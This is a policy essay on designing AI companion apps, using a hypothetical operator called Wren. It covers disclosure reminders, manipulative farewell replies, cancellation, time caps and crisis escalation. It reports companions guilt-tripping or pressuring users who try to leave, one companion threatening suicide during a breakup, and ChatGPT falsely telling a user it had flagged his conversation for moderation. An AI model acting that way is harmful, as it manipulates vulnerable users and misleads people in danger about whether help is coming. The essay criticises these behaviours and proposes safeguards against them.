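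The claim that users already know they are talking to AI is persuasive. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). These children can evidently tell the two apart. The claim that reminders make users confide more is weaker, because telling people something they already know may not change what they disclose. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which people hold back from a more human-seeming AI because they fear its judgement. If that is right, making a companion more obviously mechanical could lead some users to tell it more.

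Users' accounts suggest that reminding people their companion isn't real might hurt some users and help others. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user wrote that remembering, while in a low mood, that the bot was "entirely fictitious" made the loneliness worse. Another described an attachment that had once become almost delusional, with the characters seeming more real and sentient than intended.

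No published trial appears to have given timed reminders to some companion users and withheld them from others. The closest experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), concerns persuasion on policy questions. One group saw a notice and a constant banner stating that they were chatting with AI. Another group also learned that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and read its instructions. Disclosing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Attachment may work differently, but the result suggests telling users a companion's purpose as well as the fact that it is AI. For example, Wren could explain in its settings that it earns money when subscribers renew and that the companion's messages must never ask them to renew.

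Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report bigger social effects, which offers indirect support for reminders. A reminder that made the companion seem less human might reduce those effects, but it could reduce good ones as well as bad, and they didn't test reminders.

New York legislator Alex Bores makes the best case for repeating the reminder. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says that people who know they are talking to an AI still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. His argument answers the objection that users already know they are talking to an AI, because people can know something without having it in mind. The Chinese scholar Liu Xiaochun would target reminders at users who begin to confuse virtual and real relationships. This seems sensible, but the operator would have to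 detect that confusion in private conversations.

Telling people at the outset that they are talking to AI is justified even if it does nothing to reduce attachment, because an operator shouldn't profit from a user's mistaken belief that the companion is human. Repeated notices interrupt the conversation, so they need to do enough good to justify that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats disclosure as a basic safeguard that may not be enough alone, and describes subtler cues, such as persistent labels, artificial-looking avatars and voices that don't perfectly copy human speech.

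Wren should put a small "AI" label beside the companion's name, visible throughout the conversation. The app, not Theo, should deliver the timed notices, because "remember, I can never hold you" in Theo's voice could easily become another emotional appeal. In New York a notice can come early but not late, so Wren can send it during a lull in the third hour instead of interrupting a user who is describing her mother's death. "You're talking to an AI, not a person" is enough. Wren can also test lawful wordings and timings by assigning them at random to adults who agree to take part, then asking them the next day about distress and control over their use.

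### What adults may choose

None of these laws stops an adult from having a romantic companion, though New York requires an age check first. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* describes chatbot bills as attempts "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship". A legislature has much better grounds for doing that for a 13-year-old than for a 40-year-old who understands the product and enjoys it. The trials of companions don't justify a ban for adults either, because none of them isolated the effect of romance. Romance might deepen attachment more than friendship does, but that is a reason to study it and let users opt in rather than ban it.

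Wren can allow a romance only when an adult user starts it, through a setting or a plain request, and never have the companion suggest one. The rules on guilt, isolation and secrecy should still apply, because agreeing to romance doesn't mean agreeing to everything a partner might do.

A user who asks for a jealous lover is a harder case. Jealousy of a rival at an imaginary masked ball is part of the story. But if she mentions that she is having dinner with her actual sister and the character sulks, the story has started to affect her evening. Wren could let characters be jealous of invented people but not of real ones. The model will sometimes get this wrong, and some adults will resent the limit because they asked for a jealous character. However, losing some realism is less harmful than cancelling dinner to avoid a sulk.

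Role-play also complicates the rule against claiming to be human. A character in an adult user's role-play can reasonably say that he was born in Lyon in 1890. But if the user steps out of the story and asks whether a person is typing, the companion has to say no. Washington's rule applies even if the user doesn't ask, so a cautious operator there would also keep the AI label on screen during role-play.

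Rules on flattery and opinions can also remove encouragement that does a child good. The Business Council objected that New York's bill would stop a tutor from saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". The final law still restricts opinions, but a tutor can often describe the work instead. "That's right, and you showed every step" also gives the pupil more information. Reassurance is harder to replace, such as telling a child "You'll be fine" the night before a swimming gala.

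The council also pointed out that the bill would prevent a wellbeing app from asking "How are you feeling?" first. Feature (e) keeps that restriction, even though some unhappy children won't raise the subject themselves. California's test of proportion works better for encouragement. Under it, a companion can probably tell a child who has revised for an hour that she worked hard, but not that she is a genius.

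How much a limit burdens users depends largely on whether it is a default, which somebody can change, or a prohibition, which nobody can. Under Adam's Law, a parent can change a child's time limits, notifications and memory settings, but can't authorise simulated romance or claims of consciousness. New York's S9051B prohibits twelve features for children, even if a parent would allow them, and blocks them by default for adults, who can unlock them with an age check. Read alone, S9051B would let an operator unlock even feature (i), which includes promoting suicide. No operator should treat that as permission, and other laws require protections for suicidal users of any age.

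For adults, Wren should use defaults for matters of taste, such as pet names, praise and romance. It should use prohibitions where the companion would be working against the user, for example by lying about being human, encouraging isolation or urging secrecy. A default that takes one tap to change leaves adults free to choose, but many will experience it as a prohibition if they have to show a passport to change it. Switching back should be equally easy, so that someone who turned on romance after a divorce can turn it off six months later without going through a breakup with the companion.

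## Making it easy to leave and limiting long use

An operator can make it harder for users to stop talking to a companion or harder to continue. If a user says she wants to leave and the companion asks her to stay ten more minutes, stopping becomes harder. A notice that she has been talking for two hours adds friction to continuing. Operators should remove obstacles to leaving, because these work against what the user has just said she wants. Friction against continuing may help users or merely annoy them, so an operator needs some reason to think it works.

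An "Are you sure?" prompt makes it harder to leave when it appears after a user taps "End conversation", but it discourages long use when it appears after they tap "Keep talking" at two in the morning.

### What companions do when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) studies these farewells and reports them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. A goodbye gives the product a chance to respond before the user leaves.

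The researchers audited six apps to find out how companions respond to a goodbye. A simulated user exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two people classified each one. They found manipulative tactics in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the replies from Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing.

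Across all 1,200 farewells in this audit, 31% drew a manipulative reply. The figure usually quoted is 37%, which leaves out Flourish. Another abstract of the work, in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Speaker Series Julian De Freitas*, gives 43%. The gap between apps matters more than any of these averages because it shows that an operator can avoid the behaviour.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

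| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
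| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

The much-quoted finding that manipulative replies raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from the last column. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, people sent about 3.4 more messages, over 14 times the average after a plain farewell. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing. The hint also kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds.

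Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Anger helped to explain why they wrote more after each of the five tactics, but it didn't keep them there longer, and many of their angry replies were short rebukes. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned the companion's replies at random but could only ask people about their feelings afterwards.

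The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite. When Jessie pleaded, one participant offered the reassurance "You have been more than enough." An operator that measured success by messages sent would count these people as engaged.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so this tactic evidently doesn't need an established relationship.

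Manipulation hurts the company more when it is obvious. A further 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. After the hint of one more thing it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. The tactic that held people longest therefore did no measurable harm to the company, and an operator acting only in its own interest would have little reason to drop it. These were stated intentions after one exchange, though, and actual cancellations might differ.

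The experiments involved more than 3,300 adults, but all were paid participants in brief, one-off encounters, and the audit used simulated users. Together they show that several popular apps do this by default and that it works on people with no attachment to the character. They don't show how much time regular users lose or whether any operator intended the behaviour. A report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, traces the risks of chatbots to both the underlying models and design choices in the interface (CDT, 2026). Retraining the model would therefore not remove a guilt-inducing message that someone had written into the cancellation page.

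### When the user is attached

Guilt may matter more in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had AI partners when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. The companions typically ended each turn with a follow-up question, so conversations had no natural stopping point.

One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged in again years later, it said it had missed her. Another participant's companion kept sending her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" A third tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion based on a book character, and it threatened to kill itself. She told the researchers she was now scared to try another AI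 relationship.

The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships, so it can't establish how common this is. It does reveal pressures that a 15-minute chat with a stranger would miss.

Recognizing manipulation may protect people only partly. The April 2026 abstract of the farewell work adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to let curiosity keep them chatting, which De Freitas calls "an important cognitive defense". But one of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, and still thought the companion might need her company. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* quotes researchers who argue that dark patterns can work on people who know they are talking to an AI, because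 the patterns exploit ordinary habits such as returning a kindness. Awareness probably weakens a cliffhanger more than it weakens guilt, so warning users about manipulative goodbyes is a poor substitute for removing those messages.

### Specifying a good exit

Wren's exit rule can be short: recognise a goodbye, answer it once, stop, and send nothing afterwards to bring the user back.

Recognising a goodbye is the hardest part. "I ought to sleep" is a goodbye even though it doesn't contain the word, while "She said goodbye and shut the door" may be a line in a story. If a message is ambiguous, the detector should lean towards treating it as a goodbye. A user who didn't mean to leave then gets a slightly abrupt reply and can carry on, whereas a missed goodbye can leave someone negotiating with a chatbot late at night to end the conversation. A goodbye that may signal suicide needs the crisis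 procedure instead.

The reply to a goodbye should be warm and should not ask a question, raise a new subject, or mention the companion's feelings or the user's return. When Dana writes that she ought to sleep, Theo can answer, "Good night, Dana. Sleep well." One companion that Chen and Hiniker studied sent a user off to school with "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went." From a product, this message sets an appointment to come back, even though many people would find it friendly, as it would be from a parent. Wren should leave it out unless the user has asked for a check-in.

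A checker can enforce most of this by blocking any reply to a goodbye that contains a question. It must also catch cliffhangers such as "There's something I never told you", which encourage the user to stay without asking a question. The companion also shouldn't end every ordinary turn with a question, because the user would then have to leave one unanswered whenever they end the conversation.

China's interim measures, as summarised by Latham & Watkins, require operators to offer convenient ways to exit, such as an on-screen button, a voice command or a keyword. Operators must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Ignoring the user's goodbye, one of the six tactics in the farewell audit, breaks this rule, and the other five would be hard to defend under it. The rule protects users of any age, whereas California's rule against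 discouraging breaks covers only children.

After the goodbye, Wren should send only reminders the user requested, such as one to take a tablet at nine, until she comes back. It should not send a message from Theo saying he has been thinking about her exam, or a vague alert designed to make her open the app to read it. Chen and Hiniker describe how dating apps used "someone likes you" teasers that drew people back or led them to buy subscriptions. They also describe a US Federal Trade Commission order that restricted deceptive advertising by Match Group and required it to simplify cancellation.

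### Cancelling and deleting

Cancelling a subscription should take no more steps than starting one, and the companion should not be involved. The cancellation page can state when the paid features end and what the user keeps. Wren can ask why someone is leaving or offer a discount after confirming the cancellation, so that neither delays it.

Removing an app from a phone usually doesn't end the subscription or delete the account, though many people will assume it does both. Wren should explain this on its cancellation page. Few unprompted messages make leaving easier, but a billing reminder does, so if a subscriber hasn't opened the app for two months, Wren should send a plain email saying that they are still paying and how to stop.

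"Hide", "archive" and "delete" also need separate, accurate labels. One teenager on Reddit thought they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats missing. A one-week waiting period before a whole account is deleted protects people who delete on impulse, but it also keeps the companion within easy reach of someone trying to quit. Wren should therefore let users choose between the waiting period and immediate deletion. Theo says nothing about the deletion in either case.

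### How teenagers try to stop, and why they go back

Making it easy to leave helps only if the user can stay away. The best accounts of what happens after users try to leave come from teenagers on Reddit. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2026, first released in July 2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who indicated that they were 13 to 17. Because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", their figures describe teenagers who were worried about their use and can't show how many teenagers have a problem.

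Most of those who wanted to stop had noticed what they were losing by using the app. One had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting any closer to a real relationship. In 36 posts, teenagers asked other users how to quit. In another 18, the writers described using the app less as they made friends, started dating or got busy with other things, often without deciding to stop. "Once I got a boyfriend," one wrote, there was no reason to role-play with a bot.

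In 15 posts, teenagers described quitting and going back. Several had deleted and reinstalled the app many times, and one always reinstalled it when feeling low. Others missed the characters or felt they had abandoned them. Deleting the app had removed their usual way of coping with a bad evening without replacing it.

This suggests that Wren should allow for users needing to quit more than once. When Dana deletes her account, the app could invite her to write a short note to herself about why she is leaving, then show it to her if she signs up again. It could also let her choose a waiting period, so that if she reinstalls Wren at midnight, it won't open until the next day. Both ideas are untested, and neither gives her someone else to talk to, which seems to have helped many of the teenagers who stopped.

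Restrictions also drove some teenagers away. In 17 posts, users said they left because stricter filters made the characters dull, and one gave up when the filter started blocking hugs. Namvarpour and colleagues count this among the unintended harms of abrupt restrictions, because the needs that brought the teenagers to the app remained. That is a fair concern, but the posts don't show whether these users were worse off for leaving.

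*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by the same research group, draws on 3,930 posts from many Reddit communities. A language model classified the posts as probably written by teenagers, so some of the users may be adults. One user described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". A third woke to find the site down and had a panic attack.

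Paid plans also made leaving harder. One user kept renewing because losing access felt unbearable. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that users be able to delete memories, reset the relationship or leave without emotional pressure, and that a companion never express jealousy, neediness or distress when someone goes. Their evidence can't show that these changes would reduce dependence, but users would lose very little if companies made them.

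### Reminders, caps and notifications

Some people will want help to stop, or will need limits that they haven't asked for. The main options catch different kinds of use:

| Measure | Example in law | Use it can interrupt | Use it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | China: after every two hours of continuous use | A long session in which someone has lost track of time | Shorter sessions, and anyone who dismisses the reminder |
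| Session cap | California, for minors: one hour | One long conversation | A user who takes a short break and starts again |
| Daily cap | California, for minors: two hours | Repeated sessions on the same day | Time spent on other operators' companions |
| No push notifications | California, for minors: off by default | Visits that the app prompts | Visits that the user starts |

California's limits come from Adam's Law and apply from 1 July 2027 unless a parent with a linked account changes them. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, the daily cap covers all of one operator's companions together. The session cap applies to time with "a companion chatbot", and the law doesn't define how long a break must be before a new session begins. On a platform with thousands of characters, a child might start a new session by switching to another character. For the session cap to work, an operator should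 count time across all its characters and require a minimum break, perhaps 15 minutes.

China's two-hour reminder doesn't force users to stop. China also requires time limits in the special mode for minors, but the Latham & Watkins summary doesn't include the number of hours.

Dana talks to Theo for 90 minutes every night. If she were under 18 and in California, the session cap would stop her after an hour, but she could return after a break and still be within the daily cap. A 15-year-old who opens Wren 20 times a day for five minutes each time, including during lessons, spends 100 minutes a day on it without triggering the reminder or the caps.

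His pattern may be the more worrying one. In a survey of young adults who use AI chatbots, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that how often people turned to a chatbot, and how their use had changed, may be better signs of dependence than session length. If that holds for companions, the session cap limits the weaker sign. Turning off notifications addresses frequency more directly. Wren could also show users how their use has changed, for example that they opened the app 140 times this week and 60 times in the same week last month. The count should appear in the app's settings or a weekly summary, without comment from the companion.

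### Does friction work?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders, session caps or daily caps on AI companions. In the closest experiment, 24 people completed short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six that were deliberately awkward to use (Chen and Gero, 2026, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*). One of the six rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, and another hid its answers and revealed them for only 15 seconds at a time.

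All six obstacles made the tasks take more time and effort, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. People changed how they worked to suit each obstacle, and the same obstacle could help one person and hinder another. The aim was to keep people thinking while they used a chatbot, and the experiment didn't test whether friction made anyone stop using it. For Wren, the most useful part is a design the researchers discarded, which withheld each reply until after a long wait. They thought this would feel punitive in a conversation, but accepted that such delays may suit products meant to discourage use.

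There is more evidence from social media, where research reviewed by Chen and Gero found that reminders of users' goals, time limits, lockouts and delayed access reduced distraction and mindless scrolling. Some designs also gave people a greater sense of control, though these interventions annoyed people too. The results probably apply to someone who opens Wren out of habit, but less so to someone who opens it because she is lonely and knows what she wants from it, since pausing to think will only confirm her reason. Companion apps can also send messages pleading with users to stay, which social media feeds don't do, so users may find a reminder harder to act on.

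Namvarpour and colleagues cite work on video games which found that players were less frustrated when they could pause or save before leaving than when they had to quit in the middle of a quest. A companion can similarly bring a scene to a close and save the user's place. Gambling is a less helpful comparison for time caps, because a deposit limit prevents a measurable loss of money, whereas an hour with a companion may be a loss for one user and the best part of the day for another.

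Wren can fill some of this gap by randomly assigning consenting adults to no limit, a reminder at a time they choose, or a cap they set. Two months later, it could compare how many in each group report failing to cut back. It should also ask about sleep and time on other companions, because people who use Wren less may be sleeping more or may have switched to another companion.

Until results like these exist, the case for each measure depends largely on how much users would lose if it didn't work. They would lose almost nothing from a plain goodbye and silent notifications, so Wren can adopt those for everyone. A reminder that doesn't work is a minor nuisance, but a cap takes away something people value even if it doesn't help them.

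### Should adults have caps?

A compulsory cap would restrict many adults to protect a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, Wren would have 1,380 such users among its 920,000 adults. The rate is probably higher for a companion app, since people come to it for a relationship. But even if it were ten times higher, more than 98% of the adults subject to a cap would show no such signs, and attachment alone doesn't mean the rest are being harmed.

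Many adults also stop without help. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up survey had kept chatting, but the trial had assigned them the app. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey had also stopped, and they had chosen the app themselves. Both results are evidence against assuming that adults in general can't stop, though they don't help someone who has tried five times and failed.

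If a user can't stop, a limit she sets herself harms her autonomy less than one the operator imposes. Dana could tell her companion, Wren, to close at 11:30 on weeknights. If she can undo this with one tap, the limit will fail as soon as it takes effect. Wren could therefore apply stricter limits immediately and looser ones the next day, as some gambling sites do with deposit limits. Dana then couldn't give herself ten more minutes that night, but she could still remove the limit altogether the next day.

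The people who most need a voluntary limit may never set one. Wren can offer a limit to anyone who reports a failed attempt to cut back, and can make the setting easy to find. Imposing a cap on adults whom a detector classes as dependent would be hard to justify, because it would mean analysing their conversations for signs of a problem and acting on a guess, with so little evidence that caps help.

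A default time limit is easier to justify for children, because adults already limit much of a child's day and a default that a parent can lift is milder than a ban. But there is still little evidence that a two-hour cap will benefit them, and nothing in the research supports choosing two hours over one or three.

### Cut-offs and other apps

A cap can do harm at the moment it takes effect. Suppose a 15-year-old has spent 58 minutes working up to telling his companion about his parents' divorce. If the screen locks two minutes later, he may feel shut out for bringing it up. Adam's Law allows no extra time to finish a conversation, so Wren has to make time within the hour. The app could show a notice at 45 minutes, and from 50 minutes the companion could stop opening new subjects and help him finish the current one. It might say, "We'll have to stop soon. Is there someone at home you could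 talk to about this tonight?" Wren should then save the conversation so he can return to it. If he is in crisis, he needs an exception to the cap and a way to reach a person who can help.

A user who reaches the cap can also switch to another app. Because California's daily limit applies to each operator separately, a child with three companion apps can lawfully spend six hours a day on them. If some of those apps have weaker filters than Wren, the cap would make the child less safe even as Wren's own figures improved.

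How often users switch services is unclear. In the earlier Reddit study, only six of the 318 posts mentioned trying similar sites. One user in the later study by Namvarpour and colleagues said that a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. Others tried to keep theirs by copying old conversations into a new account, and one built a replacement platform because waiting for access to return was intolerable. Attachment to a particular companion may make users less likely to switch, but it also makes losing access more painful.

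A limit set on the phone can cover every companion app at once without requiring the operators to share data about the child. It won't cover a school laptop or a friend's tablet. Wren can point parents to the phone's controls when they link an account, and can ask the young people in its weekly survey whether they used another companion after reaching the limit. If many say yes, Wren should reconsider how abruptly its sessions end before tightening the cap further.

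## Responding to a crisis and deciding who is told

Wren's time caps and plain goodbyes need exceptions for users in danger. The operator has to decide in advance how the companion will respond to a crisis and when anyone else will find out.

### An escalation path

Wren could use six steps:

| Step | When Wren takes it | What happens | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | On every message | Software looks for warning signs | Nobody |
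| 2. Respond | Any plausible sign | The companion answers kindly and asks directly about suicide | Nobody |
| 3. Offer a crisis line | Any expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A button calls or texts the line | The crisis line, if the user contacts it |
| 4. Follow up | Signs continue after the offer | The companion asks again and helps the user think of someone to tell | Nobody, unless the user tells them |
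| 5. Review | Signs are severe or keep returning | A trained person reads the relevant messages | The reviewer |
| 6. Contact someone | The reviewer finds a credible threat to life that could be carried out soon | Wren contacts a parent, a trusted contact or an emergency service | That person or service |

If a user writes that they have already hurt themselves badly, the companion should go straight to the last two steps. For most users the order matters, because a mistake at step 6 can bring police to their home, while one at step 2 leads only to an awkward question.

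### Single messages and patterns

A detector can classify each message separately. "I'm going to kill myself tonight" should trigger a response even if it is the first thing the user has written. This approach is fast and needs no history, but it raises false alarms over phrases like "this essay is killing me" and stories in which characters die.

It also misses people who never say anything explicit. A user might write on Monday that everyone would be better off without him, on Thursday that he has given away his guitar, and on Sunday that he wants to thank Theo for everything. A detector that looks for patterns would connect these messages, but it would have to keep some record of what people said weeks ago, including the great majority who are in no danger.

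Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in child development real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or self-harm came up, while the experts looked at how often it came up and whether it was getting worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that detectors may need both methods. Wren could respond immediately to one explicit statement of intent and use patterns to find people who only hint.

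Chatbots still respond less reliably to hints of a crisis than to explicit statements. Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that rates technology for families, and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

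### Why most alerts can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 1,500 of Wren's million weekly users would have such conversations.

Suppose Wren's detector catches 90% of the people at risk. What the alerts are worth then depends mostly on how often it wrongly flags everyone else:

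| False-positive rate | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

A detector that is right about 99% of safe users is still wrong about seven out of every eight people it flags as at risk because, as with Wren's age checks, the larger group produces most of the errors. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

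Both versions of the detector miss 150 at-risk people every week. Moving from the first row to the second requires a better detector, because a stricter threshold would miss more people, as it does in age checks.

False alerts also add up over time. If every user had the same 1% chance of a false alert each week, about 41% would get at least one within a year. In practice, the share would probably be lower because the same people, such as those who write murder mysteries, would set off alerts repeatedly and grow very tired of them.

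The 0.15% figure is uncertain. It comes from OpenAI's own detection methods, which also make mistakes, and the company warned that the figure might change materially. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer one. The rate may also be higher on a companion app, because people use ChatGPT for practical tasks such as spreadsheets as well as for emotional support. If 0.5% of Wren's users were at risk, the detector with a 1% error rate would be right about 31% of the users it flagged.

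Psychosis and mania are emergencies too. OpenAI estimates that around 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of one or the other. At that rate, Wren would have 700 such users, some of whom would also be among the 1,500.

Detection is still useful. An alert that is right 12% of the time is far too unreliable to justify calling a user's family, but it is accurate enough for the companion to ask a kind question. Many of the people it wrongly flags will be unhappy and glad to be asked.

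### What the companion does

When Dana writes to Theo, her AI companion, that she can't see the point of going on, he could reply, "Thank you for telling me. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The question is blunt because a vague one is easy to dodge. If Theo has been playing a character, he should stop. He shouldn't promise to keep the conversation secret, suggest that only he understands her, or recite a hotline number and change the subject.

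In a crisis, the app should show a button that calls or texts a crisis line in the user's country (988 in the United States) and stays on screen while the conversation continues. Texting lets a teenager who shares a bedroom ask for help without being overheard. California requires operators to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy.

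Models still mishandle conversations about suicide and self-harm fairly often. OpenAI's October 2025 update scored 91% on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to go badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. It also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, where models had tended to do worse. But the clinicians who graded replies on suicide and other mental health topics agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so these scores depend partly on whose judgement the test uses.

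Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports worse results from outside tests of the under-18 version that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Child psychiatrists judged beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give a referral for more than one in four of those prompts. The testers used accounts in a single region and didn't measure how closely their scores agreed, but scoring differences alone are unlikely to explain that many misses.

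A companion can also falsely claim to have escalated a conversation. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told one user that his conversation had triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it had also raised the alarm manually. Steven Adler, a researcher who spent four years at OpenAI, pointed out that it had no ability to do so. Someone in danger who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. The app, rather than the companion, should tell the user that a reviewer or relative has been notified, and only after this has happened.

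### Following up

If Dana ignores the button and keeps writing about death, showing her the button again probably won't help. Theo can ask what stopped her from calling. If she hates the phone, she could text instead. If she would rather talk to her sister, Theo can help her write the first message.

Oregon's law requires something like this. According to Tobey and colleagues, operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the AI provides "additional intervention" when a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs.

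Following up the next day is harder in New York. If Wren hasn't verified that a user is an adult, asking her "You were in a bad way last night. How are you today?" seems to break S9051B's rules on both unprompted emotional questions and earlier health information. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. Until New York clarifies its rule, the app could show a standing crisis line link to a user it flagged the day before, without mentioning the earlier conversation, though this is a poor substitute for asking how she is.

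### Human review

A human reviewer can notice what software misses, for example that a suicide note belongs to a character in a play. But at ten minutes each, the 11,335 weekly alerts from Wren's weaker detector would occupy about 47 full-time reviewers, while the better detector's 2,349 would occupy about ten. Wren should spend its money on the detector first, and send reviewers only the cases that look severe or keep recurring.

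Even good reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of the people truly at risk and wrongly uphold 5% of the false alerts. They would pass on 1,215 real cases and 499 mistaken ones from the weaker detector's alerts. Calling relatives in every case would mean nearly 500 unnecessary calls each week, which is too many, so being "at risk" can't be the threshold for calling anyone.

OpenAI has described a plan in which automated systems find safety problems. Under this plan, only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, may reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This protects the privacy of nearly everyone, but it could leave the team with a long queue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to trawl through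 and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

A message sent on Friday night may sit in a review queue until Monday, when it is too late to help with that night's crisis. Wren should therefore staff reviews around the clock, set a target of minutes for reviewing the most severe cases, and publish how often it meets that target. If it can't afford to do this, it should state in its settings that reviewers might not read a message in time.

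Quick human action is possible on smaller products. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps with licensed human professionals are safer. In its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and people who sign up for mental health care probably expect someone to be watching.

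### Whom the law requires operators to tell

All 12 of the state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The laws differ much more on what happens after that:

| | California (Adam's Law) | China | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Children | All ages | All ages |
| Trigger | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | A threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a major loss of property | Suicidal thoughts that continue after the user receives crisis resources |
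| Required action | Notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line | Intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact | Further intervention by the AI, based on clinical practice |
| If a relative is dangerous | No notice to a parent if it could put the child at risk of serious harm | No exception in the summary by Latham & Watkins | The rule concerns how the AI responds, not contact with relatives |

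California law lets an operator connect a child to the 988 crisis line without ever telling a parent, even if the parent's account is linked and the operator believes the child may die that night. The law probably allows this because many children have no linked parent and some have a dangerous one. But a company that wants to avoid difficult phone calls could also use the crisis line as its only response for every child.

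The choice ends once an operator knows that a child has died or "engaged in serious self-harm based on the child user's conversations". The operator must then notify a parent, if practicable, and preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. The wording could mean that the conversations caused the self-harm or only that they revealed it. On the second reading, an operator would have to notify a parent if a child told the companion about a suicide attempt the month before. The duty to notify lacks the explicit exception for a dangerous parent that applies to the earlier notice, so an operator that didn't want to tell a violent father would have to argue that telling him isn't "practicable".

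China's rule is simpler and broader. Operators must collect details for a guardian or emergency contact when someone registers, and contact that person if the user's life seems to be in danger. Adults can't opt out. The rule makes it less likely that a company will know about a crisis and tell no one, but it requires people to name a contact before they can use the app, including those who came to it because they didn't want anyone to know.

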